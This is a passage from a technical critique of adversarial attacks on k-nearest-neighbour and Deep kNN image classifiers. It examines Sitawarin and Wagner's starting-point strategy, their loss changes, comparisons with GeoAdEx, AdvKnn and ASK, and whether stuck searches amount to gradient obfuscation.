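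GeoAdEx was often slower, sometimes by a factor of ten, but it kept finding smaller changes when Sitawarin and colleagues gave it more time. The 2020 attack improved little with extra time. They used that time for longer and finer searches rather than more starting points, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger q would have helped.

### Does a sample of another class guarantee success?

Sitawarin and Wagner say they start from samples of another class to guarantee that the attack succeeds. The guarantee holds only if the classifier gives the starting sample a wrong label and the attack keeps that sample as a fallback. Even then, the change to the input may be large.

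Their pseudocode doesn't quite meet these conditions. In the text, the attack starts from samples that the model classifies as another class, but the pseudocode selects samples by their true class. When attacking a 3, it could therefore pick an unusual 8 surrounded by 3s, which a classifier with k = 5 may label 3. The attack then adds noise, which could also restore the correct label. It checks the label only periodically, so the image could cross back over the boundary before the first check. An evaluator who wants the guarantee should classify and save the sample before adding noise.

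### How much the starts contributed

Sitawarin and Wagner give no figures for their claim that noise alone didn't completely solve the problem of local minima. The success rates of 94% to 97% come from the 2019 attack, which starts at the original image, so they don't measure how well noise works.

The gain in success rate is also small in absolute terms. The 2019 attack failed on 12 images across three models, and the 2020 attack succeeded on all 12. Besides the starting points, Sitawarin and Wagner changed the loss, the threshold, the guide samples and the optimiser, and made the attack save the best image found so far. The 2019 attack checked for success only at steps 320, 360 and 400, so it could have found an adversarial example and then moved away from it, as in the silent successes that Pintor and colleagues describe. Any of these changes could explain some of the 12 additional successes.

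A fair test would take little computation. Setting q to 0 removes the other-class starts and changes nothing else. An evaluator could compare three extra runs from noise with three runs from samples of another class, using the same loss and number of steps. Sitawarin and Wagner report no such comparison.

Later work suggests that the loss matters a great deal. *AdvKnn* (2019) trains a small network to imitate the neighbours' vote and uses its gradients. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ASK*, use a loss that compares the image with its nearest neighbours from every class:

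−log( S_y / (S_y + sum of S_c over the other classes c) )

Here S measures how similar the image's features are to those of its K nearest training examples in a class, and y is the true class. The formula resembles the cross-entropy loss, with similarities in place of the network's class scores. The attack lowered Deep kNN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet by at least 13 percentage points more than AdvKnn and the 2019 attack did. The main comparison doesn't include the 2020 attack, so it doesn't show which of the two newer attacks is stronger.

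### Is it gradient obfuscation?

Sitawarin and Wagner call the stuck searches "a mild instance of the gradient obfuscation problem". They explain that the neural network makes the search non-convex, so a good starting point is important.

The neural network can't fully explain the failures, because the 2019 attack also failed on 3% of images against ordinary kNN, which has no network. That attack's sigmoid loss is non-convex even without a network. The 2020 loss is also non-convex, even on raw pixels, because pushing the image away from correct-class guides can create several local minima.

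The vote masks gradients in the broad sense, since its gradient is zero almost everywhere even though adversarial examples exist. When a defence such as Deep kNN uses the vote, it also meets the narrower definition of Athalye and colleagues, because the masking follows from the defence's design. This masking is a case of shattered gradients, which the substitute loss repairs in a way similar in spirit to BPDA.

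The searches get stuck after this repair, when the attack is following correct gradients of a substitute loss. The attacker chose that loss and the defence's design doesn't require it, so the narrow definition doesn't fit. The broad definition fits only if it covers every gradient that leads to a poor local minimum, in which case the earlier one-dimensional example would also count as masking. It is more accurate to say that the searches get stuck in local minima of the substitute loss. This also explains why a new starting point could help here but not with the vote itself.
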